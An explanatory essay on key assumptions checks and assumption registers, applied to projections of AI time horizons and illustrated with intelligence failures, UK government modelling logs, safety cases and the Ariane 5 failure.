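# Key assumptions checks and assumption registers for AI capability projections

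## Evidence, assumptions and overconfidence in a projection

A projection of AI capability states what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, such as "AI systems will do month-long software tasks by 2028". It combines observed data with premises about how the data will continue and what they mean. Intelligence analysts examine such premises with a key assumptions check, in which they list what a judgment relies on and challenge each item. Engineers, government modellers and accountants do something similar with an assumption register, a table that they keep up to date. Both techniques depend on knowing what counts as an assumption and what it means for a forecaster to be overconfident.

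### What the sentence about 2028 contains

A similar example appears in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and used the results to calculate a time horizon for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, warns against interpreting it as the time an AI can work alone.

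The sentence about 2028 combines measurements, choices about how to express them, and two assumptions. Kwa and colleagues measured how long people took and whether each model passed or failed. They chose to express difficulty as human working time, set the success rate at 50%, and count a month as 167 working hours. These choices matter because at an 80% success rate the same models have horizons four to six times shorter, which delays any given milestone by well over a year at METR's doubling time of about seven months. The first assumption is that horizons will keep growing. The second is that a month-long horizon on test tasks is sufficient for doing month-long software work, which often involves other people, changing conditions and no automatic scoring.

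Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between continuation and sufficiency in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They ask whether the current trajectory will continue and, separately, whether it leads to the capability being forecast. A person can accept one and reject the other, since time horizons on METR's tasks could keep doubling on schedule while the work of real software teams changed much more slowly.

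Many forecasters start from training compute, the total computing resources used to develop a model. Because compute is an input, projecting ability from it requires a further assumption about how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

An *assumption*, or premise, is a statement that a conclusion relies on but that the available evidence does not establish. *Evidence* means observations and measurements with their stated errors, not what people infer from them. A *projection* is a statement of what follows if given assumptions hold, and a *forecast* also includes how likely the outcome is. A *key assumption*, also called a "linchpin" or "load-bearing assumption", is one whose failure would change the conclusion. In the example, continued growth is a key assumption. Many other assumptions can fail without doing harm. If a working month has 160 hours instead of 167, for instance,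 the date moves by about two weeks.

### Stated and unstated, number and form

Kwa and colleagues state one key assumption in their projection. By extrapolation, they predict that AI will be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks". Such conditions get lost easily. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) quote the prediction from "within 5 years" onward and leave out the "if", even though it would have helped their argument against the extrapolation.

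Other premises are never stated. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a seven-month doubling in time horizon into AI systems becoming "over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is right (2 to the power 12/7 is about 3.3), but the conclusion follows only if a system with three times the horizon is three times as capable. The same passage acknowledges that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but it doesn't mention this premise about what "capable" means, which is arguably the stranger of the two.

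Sarma and colleagues are more explicit about their assumptions. They say they largely assume that current trends in investment, scaling and improvement will continue, and they name what could end them, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and regulation. They also say that they do not work out the alternative in detail, so readers know about that choice and can disagree with it.

Some assumptions set a number, and others set the form of the curve, meaning its general shape. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of compute growth and the verification of limits on AI, makes both kinds in one equation. It sets installed computing capacity at K(t) = K₀e^(gt), with t in months and g = (ln 2)/6. The exponential is the form, and the value of g, which makes capacity double every six months, is the number. A reader who doubts the number can change the doubling time to twelve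 months and rerun the model, which reduces growth over three years from 64-fold to 8-fold. But no value of g makes growth level off over time, so a reader who expects that would need a different equation.

The equation a forecaster assumes can determine the conclusion before any data are considered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses the equation Ȧ = kA^r, in which Ȧ is the speed at which some quantity A grows. When r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and when r is above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. Growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1, so economists call it a "knife-edge" case, which makes it sound very improbable. The paper replies that this conclusion comes mostly from the assumed functional form. A forecaster who varied only r would miss the possibility of growth like Ȧ = A log A, which outpaces any exponential but never reaches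 infinity in finite time.

Ge and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to METR's own data, using the horizons of 15 leading models, and find that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. Their curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They warn that this comparison is unfair, because their curve is fitted to minimise error in the horizon itself, while METR's is fitted to minimise error in its logarithm. Errors in the horizon itself come almost entirely from the few most recent models, so the choice of how to measure fit is also an assumption. They also build a more elaborate projection, which multiplies an AI model's base ability by its reasoning ability and allows each to level off. It stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026, then flattens.

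Ge and colleagues' data stop at a model from November 2025. The next evidence went against an early plateau. Sarma and colleagues report that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that month, at nearly five hours, above the exponential trend. But one estimate cannot establish the shape of the trend, and Ge and colleagues concede that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a plateau.

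### Where evidence stops

US intelligence standards require analysts to keep information and assumptions apart. With AI measurements, drawing that line takes some judgment, because a published data point already has choices inside it. Kwa and colleagues find a model's horizon h by fitting the equation

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes humans a time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. The horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, and nobody observes it directly.

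*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to which METR gave a horizon of 59 minutes even though the model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour band, which pulled the whole curve down. A differently shaped curve would have given a different horizon, so the 59-minute figure is partly a result of the curve chosen and not a direct observation. According to the post, the part of the data it criticises contains only 14 samples.

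The human completion times also depend on the researchers' choices. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the times themselves. On a small set of METR's internal coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the times depend heavily on who does the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased.

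METR has revised its figures too. In its January update of the method, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. The values changed but mostly stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that restrains extreme estimates when fitting the curve. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

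A sensible rule is to accept a published value and its stated error as evidence unless a choice behind the value could change the conclusion, and in that case to list the choice as an assumption. On an exponential trend, an error that affects all models equally has little effect on the projected date. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would slip by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at METR's pace. An error that grows or shrinks over time is more worrying because it changes the slope of the trend line, so its effect increases with every further year of extrapolation. The regularization mistake was a small error of this kind.

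### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had been studying under one name. A student who believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz, when he got three, shows *overestimation*. A student who thinks she came top when half the class did better shows *overplacement*. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers test for it by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. In the studies the paper reviews, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

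The errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy found none that reversed it. It also matters most for projections, because a forecaster can be modest about her own abilities and still give too narrow a range of years.

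Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range for the percentage score that the best AI model will reach on each of ten tests a year from now. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | 90% range | Result | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40–55 | 51 | yes |
| B | 62–70 | 78 | no |
| C | 15–30 | 22 | yes |
| D | 80–90 | 88 | yes |
| E | 33–45 | 29 | no |
| F | 50–64 | 57 | yes |
| G | 70–82 | 73 | yes |
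| H | 10–18 | 27 | no |
| I | 55–68 | 49 | no |
| J | 25–41 | 38 | yes |

Nine of the ten 90% ranges should have contained the result, but six did. Two results came in too high and two too low, so the forecaster's ranges were too narrow, not skewed towards optimism or pessimism. Adding eight points at each end would have brought the count to nine. If the ten results were independent, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a forecaster with well-calibrated 90% ranges would score six or fewer only about 1.3% of the time. But scores on AI tests tend to move together, and ten ranges that rest on one premise can all fail at once, so ten misses may be little more evidence of overconfidence than one.

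*Calibration* is the same idea for probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from nearly 2,000 national security officials. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57 or 58% of the time (the article gives both figures). These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, so they show officials' intuitions rather than the quality of finished analysis.

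The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability estimates as a single number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten statements, six of them true, gets 0.01 for each true one and 0.81 for each false one, an average of 0.33. If she had given each statement 60%, she would have scored 0.24. Giving every statement 50%, which takes no knowledge, scores 0.25.

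Friedman's officials had an average Brier score of 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely tended to be true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores about as much as their knowledge improved them. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative, by always giving the average rate, so calibration alone is a poor test of skill.

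### How an unlisted premise narrows a range

Overprecision can come from an unexamined assumption as well as from temperament. A forecaster who takes a premise for granted will build a range that covers only the cases where it holds. Suppose her range has a 90% chance of containing the truth if the present trend continues and a 20% chance if it breaks, and the trend has a 70% chance of continuing. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, so she is wrong to call it a 90% range even if she did every calculation correctly.

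METR's extrapolation is an example, though it discloses what it leaves out. Kwa and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a result moves when the inputs change. They resampled tasks, runs and models thousands of times and recorded when each version reached a one-month horizon. The resulting 80% interval was only about two years wide. Every version extended a steady exponential, so none allowed for a change in the growth rate. They note in the chart's caption that the interval excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which make up "the majority of our uncertainty". Quoting the two-year interval without that caption presents a conditional range as a forecast and overstates its precision.

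Widening a projection's date range helps when the uncertain assumption is a number, but may not help when it is the shape of the trend. If horizons level off below one month, AI systems never reach the projected one-month milestone, so no range of dates can cover that outcome. The forecaster then has to give it a separate probability, or offer only a projection that is explicitly conditional on the assumed trend, rather than a forecast.

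## How a key assumptions check is carried out

A forecaster has to know what a projection depends on before making it explicitly conditional. A key assumptions check can identify these dependencies. Analysts write down a judgment they already hold and work backwards to the premises it needs.

### From linchpins to the Primer

The technique descends from "linchpin analysis", which Douglas MacEachin promoted in the mid-1990s when he ran the CIA's analytic branch, the Directorate of Intelligence. It required analysts to state the assumptions that their argument depended on. MacEachin explained why in his foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He asked how often a logically sound forecast had gone wrong because one plausible premise was false, how often that premise had come from the analysts' own model of the situation rather than from observation, and how often information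 that cast doubt on it had been available all along.

MacEachin ordered workshops on linchpin analysis for managers and a series of notes on analytic method. Nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts attended its new course, "Tradecraft 2000", in 1996 and 1997, according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023). Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher who helped develop the approach, admitted that it took him some 20 years to see the value of structured methods in general, as quoted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016).

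The four-step version comes from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a short training manual dated 2009, where the check is the first of twelve techniques. The CIA manual must have circulated earlier, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) is a companion to it. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson then included the check in their textbook on structured analytic techniques. Selections from the textbook in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) stress that every technique leaves a record colleagues can use to see what a judgment rests on. Someone who disagrees can then point to a particular premise instead of arguing with the conclusion as a whole.

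### The four steps

The Primer recommends the check most strongly at the start of a project. Analysts can also run it before they finalise a judgment, or when a group has worked on an issue for so long that its view may have become fixed.

**The group writes down its current judgment where everyone can see it.** People in the same meeting can easily have different versions in mind, and the wording affects how many premises the judgment needs. For example, "AI systems will do month-long software tasks by 2028" needs fewer premises than "AI systems will replace software teams by 2028".

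**The group states every premise the judgment needs**, including those nobody has put in writing. For the first sentence about 2028, the group would list the continuation and sufficiency assumptions, along with any premises that seem too obvious to mention, since writers usually leave those out.

**Challenge each premise.** The group asks why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. *Key Assumptions Check*, a set of online notes on the technique, gives these questions:

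- How confident are we that the assumption is correct, and why?
- What circumstances or information might undermine it?
- Is it really an uncertainty that we have been treating as settled?
- Could it have been true in the past but be less true now?
- If it is wrong, would the judgment change significantly?

The question about the past is especially useful for a trend, because a forecaster with excellent evidence that growth was steady for six years is still only assuming it will be steady in the seventh.

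**In the fourth step, the group keeps only the premises that must be true.** It then records the conditions or information that would make each of them fail. "Must be true" here means that the judgment needs the premise, not that the premise is certain, as it meant in the third step. The premises to worry about are those that the judgment needs but that might be false. In the example, continued growth stays on the list and the 167-hour working month comes off.

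The last step can remove assumptions that matter when any one of several would be enough to support a judgment. Suppose a forecaster expects AI systems to reach some level of ability because either larger training runs or better algorithms would get them there. The forecast doesn't depend on either premise alone, so a group that follows the instructions literally will delete both, even though the forecast fails if both are false. The group would do better to list "training runs will keep growing, or algorithms will keep improving, or both" as a single premise.

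IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, a later version of the technique that follows a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, recommends including outsiders in the group and sorting the premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported. In another later version, Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, analysts reclassify an unsupported premise as a key uncertainty that needs further work. This is sensible, because the argument would still rely on the premise if analysts only deleted it from the list.

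### The Washington sniper

When a sniper was shooting people in and around Washington, DC, in October 2002, investigators assumed he was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The Primer splits this into five premises and assesses each one. The last column adds what was true.

| Premise | Assessment in the Primer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | True |
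| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | False: he had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out others carries some risk | False: he was Black |
| He has military training | Possible, but no reason to exclude untrained suspects | True: John Allen Muhammad, the older of the two men, was an Army veteran |
| He is driving a white van | A credible witness, but over 70,000 white vans in the Washington suburbs | False: a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

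The van example shows the check at its most useful. The premise was reasonable because the witness was credible. But even if it was true, investigators still had more than 70,000 vehicles to consider, and if it was false, it led everyone away from the right car. Investigators could have kept looking for vans without treating other cars as less suspicious.

Splitting up the description also shows how weak it was as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the premises are independent and have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 75%, 50% and 60%, in the order of the table. The chance that all five are true is about 19%, so the complete description is probably wrong even though each premise is at least as likely to be true as false.

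The check helps much less with the accomplice. The Primer rates "acting alone" as highly likely, the same rating it gives to "male", even though it was written after the accomplice was known. A team that did the exercise perfectly would still have expected a lone gunman, though it might have gained a reason not to dismiss a report of two men.

The example is a reconstruction, so it does not test the method. The CIA chose a case in which the premises had failed, and it could leave out the many other assumptions investigators were making at the time, most of which were presumably true. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make better judgments when they run the check before knowing the answer.

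### How a judgment about Iraq became a fact

In 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in a national intelligence estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Davis's essay on why good analysts fail, which Bruce reprinted, describes how people who are supposed to examine such a conclusion can end up using it as their starting point.

Senior regional analysts set the broad view of a government's intentions. Specialists in particular weapons then work within that view and tend to give more weight to evidence that fits it. A CIA weapons analyst said in an interview that he had accepted as "given" the principal analysts' judgment that Saddam Hussein's regime had such weapons. He examined the evidence critically, but expected to find a case for the weapon system he was studying. Davis notes that several inquiries into the estimate criticised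 this tendency.

Doubt about an assumption gets lost when one group passes its judgment to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regional analysts are 80% sure that a country has a weapons programme. A specialist judges that a suspicious truck is 90% likely to be part of the programme if there is one, and 10% likely to be some other weapons equipment if there isn't. The overall chance that the truck is weapons-related is 74%. If the specialist treats the programme as a fact, he will report 90%. The regional analysts may then cite the truck as new evidence for the programme, although their own judgment is part of the reason he found it suspicious.

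The wording of a question can assume its conclusion. A Defense Intelligence Agency manual gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly posed question because it starts from a solution. An analyst who accepts the question will search for locations and may never ask whether the weapons exist. The manual also recommends periodic reviews of information to stop assumptions and weak judgments from "becoming fact over time".

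A key assumptions check would have listed the existence of Iraq's weapons as an assumption, if someone had thought to include it. Imagining how that assumption could be false would have been harder. Davis writes that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons because he was more afraid of Iran learning he had none than of the United States believing he had some. American analysts found this hard to anticipate because it seemed irrational to them. A group that listed the assumption but couldn't think of any such motive might have finished the check more confident that the weapons existed.

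As part of its response, the CIA required the directorate's analysts and managers to attend a half-day session on analytic methods in May 2004. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), the booklet that followed, told them to re-examine their assumptions and not to keep a line of reasoning merely because it had been reliable in the past.

### What Directive 203 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the standards for written analysis across the US intelligence agencies. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. A reader should be able to tell which statements report underlying information and which convey an assumption or a judgment.

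This definition depends on a statement's role in an argument, so even a well-supported supposition can count as an assumption. Analysts don't have to state every assumption, which would make their documents very long. They should state one when it is the linchpin of an argument or fills a key gap in the information. In a projection of AI capability, the assumption that a trend will continue usually does both, because the projected date depends on it and nobody has data from the future.

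Analysts should also explain what happens to their judgment if an assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change that judgment. The "if" in Kwa and colleagues' prediction would be enough to state the assumption, but an intelligence analyst would also have to explain how the prediction would change if the condition failed, and what early sign of that a reader could look for.

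A separate standard, on uncertainty, calls for analysts to explain how, and how much, a judgment depends on assumptions. Agency heads must review finished work against the standards and train analysts in them every year. But the wording on assumptions is mostly "should", and analysts decide which assumptions are linchpins. An analyst who has mistaken an assumption for a fact can therefore comply in good faith and still leave it out.

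### Where the procedure breaks

A group cannot challenge a premise that none of its members notices, or that all of them find too plausible to question. In 1973 CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilising but still judged war with Israel unlikely, because they assumed Egypt would not attack until it had rebuilt its air force, which would take several years. Israeli intelligence agreed, which reassured the Americans, but its agreement added little because it relied on the same premise. Egypt had encouraged the belief as a deception. It planned to hold off Israel's aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles, so it didn't need to rebuild its air force first.

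The Primer's successors are right to recommend outsiders, the usual remedy, but an outsider also needs some standing to insist on an answer. In 1973, the chairman of the intelligence agencies' warning committee was such an outsider, and his involvement didn't help. According to Davis's essay, he was worried enough to call in the CIA's Middle East experts in two successive weeks. He deferred to them both times because they had studied the region for years and he had only recently begun to read about it in detail.

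A list of assumptions can also be too long to use. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a foresight office in the Canadian government, finds that workshop participants name assumptions easily but struggle to agree on which are central. Software can make this problem worse. *Key Assumptions Check* recounts how Scott Roberts used GPT-4 in 2025 to run a check on a finished report about North Korean IT workers. The model produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality", some of which were not assumptions at all because the report gave evidence for them elsewhere. Roberts had to feed the text to the model in pieces, which newer models make unnecessary, but someone would still have to decide which of the 30 mattered.

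Ranking can shorten a list of assumptions. *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to a similar exercise, first drops any assumption whose opposite would make little difference, then sorts the rest by impact and plausibility. Among high-impact assumptions, it treats those that seem plausible as more serious than those that seem doubtful, even though doubtful ones are more likely to fail. Ranking by doubt would have put the premises about Iraq's weapons and Egypt's air force near the bottom, because both seemed highly plausible. It is probably safer to select by impact alone and leave doubt for the discussion afterwards.

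The timing of the check can also cause problems. The Primer advises starting early, but its first step requires a judgment to write down. *Key Assumptions Check* (MacDonald, 2017) tells analysts to begin with a final answer and work backwards, and by then they may have a good deal invested in that answer. Davis uses the term "no think" for resistance to reopening an assumption that took a group hours or days to agree on. He also says that "challenge analysis", a related set of methods that includes devil's advocacy, usually happens after analysts have reached a strong consensus, and that they usually keep their original judgment. He still considers it worthwhile because it sometimes changes their confidence or the information they ask for. But an unchanged judgment is weak evidence that the premises were sound, because a group that didn't seriously question its premises would also keep its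 judgment.

Writing down in advance what would count as an assumption failing offers some protection, if people stick to it. A supervisor of the 1973 analysts recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw X. When X happened, they waited for Y, and then for Z, by which time the war had begun. AI forecasters can make the same mistake if, each time a result breaks their trend, they wait for the next one to settle the matter.

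The check has no rule for producing a probability, which is its most basic weakness, at least for anyone who wants one. The group answers questions about how confident it is in a premise and how much the judgment would change without it, but nobody has to combine the answers. MacDonald advises changing an analysis whose assumptions lack support, without saying by how much. The directive has no such rule either, and it allows analysts to express doubt about a premise as lower "confidence" in the basis for a judgment without changing the stated likelihood of the event.

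Probability theory does supply a rule, which is the general form of the calculation that reduced a supposed 90% range to 69%. For a judgment J and a premise A,

P(J) = P(J | A) · P(A) + P(J | not A) · (1 − P(A))

where P(J | A) is the probability of J if A is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone is 85% likely if the current trend continues and 30% likely if it breaks. If she is 95% sure that the trend will continue, the milestone has a probability of about 82%, which is "very likely" on the directive's scale. If a check reduces her confidence in the trend to 60%, the probability falls to 63%, or merely "likely".

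The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely the milestone is if the premise fails, which is not part of the check. Groups tend to skip this estimate, perhaps because they feel "then we'd be wrong" is a complete answer. The forecaster also has to know whether her original figure already allowed for a possible break in the trend, or she will lower it twice for the same doubt. The work grows quickly with the number of premises, since five premises that can each be true or false give 32 combinations. Multiplying their separate probabilities is valid only if the premises are independent, and premises about AI progress rarely are. If investment in AI collapses, for example, growth in computing power and research progress will probably both slow, so a forecaster who treats these slowdowns as independent will underestimate the chance of both happening.

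## How engineering, government and finance record assumptions

A key assumptions check can produce a list of premises that nobody is responsible for. A year later, the people who accepted a premise may have moved on, and their successors may not know it was only assumed. An assumption register is meant to prevent this. Government modellers, safety engineers, accountants and planners each use one or something similar, but they differ in what they record, who has to sign, what prompts a review of an entry, and how the record fails.

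### The UK government's assumptions log

The British version grew out of the failed 2012 competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Errors in models had contributed to bidders receiving wrong information, according to *Financial modelling in government* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Sir Nicholas Macpherson's review for the Treasury followed in 2013, and the first Aqua Book, a guide to producing sound analysis, was published in 2015.

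The current edition is *The AQuA Book* (2025) from the Government Analysis Function, which supports analysts across departments. It defines an assumptions log as a register of assumptions that have been risk-assessed and signed off by a suitable group or stakeholder. Each entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record when it was made, why, by whom, and who signed it off. The book uses "shall" for outright requirements and "should" for practices that analysts must either follow or explain why they haven't.

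The book's outright requirements include four roles: a commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. On a quick job one person can hold several of these roles, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. The rules are tighter for "business-critical" models, where a mistake could cost a great deal of money or cause legal trouble. The Department for Education's *Quality Assurance Framework* (2025) requires a named senior owner and an assurer to sign off such a model before anyone uses its output. Staff must also treat the production of any input the model relies on as business-critical.

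The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy security and net zero modelling*, a page of templates, counts as assumptions both numbers, such as a projected price, and methods, such as a way of extrapolating. The growth rate in an AI projection and the shape of its curve differ in roughly the same way. The distinction is useful because people filling in a table of inputs tend to think only of numbers. The department's *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025) also includes a check on whether analysts have logged implicit assumptions, such as that people make rational economic decisions.

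*Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for government analysts, turns the idea into a spreadsheet with 17 columns:

- an ID, a description in plain English, and the place in the code or document where the assumption applies
- the basis for the assumption, links to supporting analysis, a numerical value if it has one, and a range around that value
- the other assumptions it depends on, and the project documents that deal with it
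- the internal and external reviewers, the date of each review, and the date when the next is due
- ratings for the assumption's quality, for the sensitivity of the result to it, and for overall risk

The column for related assumptions would help a forecaster most, because a plain list makes assumptions about AI progress look more independent than they are.

Officials usually rate assumptions by traffic-light colours. *Assumptions and caveats log*, a template from 2021, uses definitions from the Home Office:

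| Rating | Quality | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reliable and well understood or documented; at best, recent validated data | Changing it has little or no effect on the output |
| Amber | Some evidence, such as a good source that is a few years old | Relevant to the output but not critical |
| Red | Little evidence, perhaps only an opinion | Changing it would drastically alter the output |

The quality and impact ratings need to stay separate because a weak assumption (red for quality) is harmless if it has little effect on the projection (green for impact), but may determine the whole projection if it is red for both.

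An assumption's quality rating in this scheme also depends on how the assumption is used. *Sample assumptions log*, which accompanies the draft guide, says that an assumption from well-documented published evidence would usually count as robust, but that analysts may need to downgrade it if they have to adapt it a lot to fit their own analysis. They would also normally lower the rating if a true value 50% away from the one they entered would not surprise them. A published growth rate for AI performance on test tasks could therefore merit a green rating in a projection about those tasks but amber or red in one about ordinary office work.

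The same sample shows how easy it is to fill in a log without thinking hard. It has 11 entries for an imaginary study of university dropouts. Assumptions 9 and 10 depend on each other. The claim that the dataset represents the population has a green rating, with "Team opinion" as its basis. Two assumptions with identical ratings for quality and sensitivity have different risk scores. One entry records that no external review has taken place, but also includes a date for it. These slips did no harm in a draft illustration, but a manager who checked only that the boxes were filled in would have missed all of them.

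Impact ratings are more trustworthy when someone has changed the assumption and rerun the model. The energy department's guidance suggests changing each important variable by 5, 10 and 20% in both directions. Such changes can matter a lot on an exponential trend. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 35-fold in three years. Lengthening the doubling time by 20% cuts that to about 20-fold, and shortening it by 20% raises it to about 86-fold. But routinely changing variables by set percentages won't prompt an analyst to try a different shape of curve.

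### What auditors found in government logs

The National Audit Office examined 12 financial models in four departments. Some had good records, but others had no log of data and assumptions, or staff had fallen behind with updating the assumptions. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, predicts how many staff it needs from a list of tasks and the time each takes. Because of gaps in the documents, the basis for those times was not always clear, and the pandemic disrupted the department's plans to gather new evidence. Such disruption is probably typical of reviews scheduled for a set date, because the events that make old assumptions doubtful also keep staff busy.

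Independent checking was also weak. A second analyst often checked the model, but usually worked in the same team as the first. In a separate audit of one department's accounts, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that had no independent verification. These were calculation errors, so they provide little direct evidence about assumptions, but a colleague who misses an error that large may also miss a doubtful assumption.

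Even a well-kept log is of little use if no one wants to know about uncertainty. Most of the models produced a single best estimate, with tests of only a few main assumptions. Modellers and commissioners said they had not done more because the software was slow, they lacked time, and the users of the results had not asked for it. Basing a decision on a best estimate alone means assuming that the combined effect of all the uncertainties is negligible, a large assumption that nobody enters in the log.

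Twelve case studies can show that these failures happen, but not how common they are. The auditors also did not compare the accuracy of models with and without logs. The problem dates back to at least 2016, when the National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* listed "unrealistic assumptions and optimism bias" among the weaknesses its staff continued to find. Templates were available by then, but *Aqua Book resources* (2015), the government's index to them, describes their use as optional.

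Publishing assumptions is a partial remedy, because outsiders can check those that insiders have stopped noticing. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published its *Assumptions log* (2017) with its plans for faster switching between suppliers. The log has columns for a pessimistic, a central and an optimistic value, and another for the source, so a reader who doubts the central estimate of how much a household saves by switching can see the alternatives. Such openness is unusual. The National Audit Office looked for public information on 75 business-critical models and found none for 45 of them.

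### Assumptions in a safety case

Engineers keep tables of assumptions too. National Grid's *NOMs Assumptions Log*, for a model of how electricity equipment wears out, has a column for the limitations or biases each assumption introduces and another for future steps to reduce them. The first entry assumes that end-of-life equipment failures follow the Weibull distribution, a standard curve in reliability engineering. It includes the caveat that the curve may not always match reality, particularly when the data are truncated.

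Safety engineers often need to know where an assumption sits in an argument, which a table does not show. Regulators in many industries ask them for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim goes in a rectangle at the top, and arrows lead down from it through narrower claims to circles that contain evidence, such as test results. An assumption, which the GSN Community Standard defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", goes in an oval marked "A" attached to the claim that depends on it. An oval marked "J" holds a justification, which explains why the engineers argued in that way.

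The word "intentionally" means that engineers who draw the oval know they have not supported the statement and want the reader to know it too. An assumption attached to a claim also covers everything below that claim, so a false assumption near the top of the diagram can undermine the whole argument, while one near the bottom may affect only a single test.

GSN has no field for a signature or review date, so these have to come from each industry's rules. In Britain, for example, the operator of an offshore oil or gas installation must have its safety case accepted by the regulator, review it thoroughly at least every five years, and get the regulator's agreement to any material change. A change to the system can therefore trigger a review between scheduled ones, which is an improvement on most government logs, but only if someone notices that the change affects an assumption.

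### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, then broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes 36 seconds of normal flight followed by the failure of both inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and motion. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

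The software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as real measurements, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a nonexistent error in direction.

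The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. The project's partners had agreed to this at several contractual levels. But the justification did not appear in the source code, and among so many other documents the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, which removed the most obvious occasion to compare the old limits with the new flight.

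The calculation was part of a procedure for aligning the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the procedure continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the calculation during flight.

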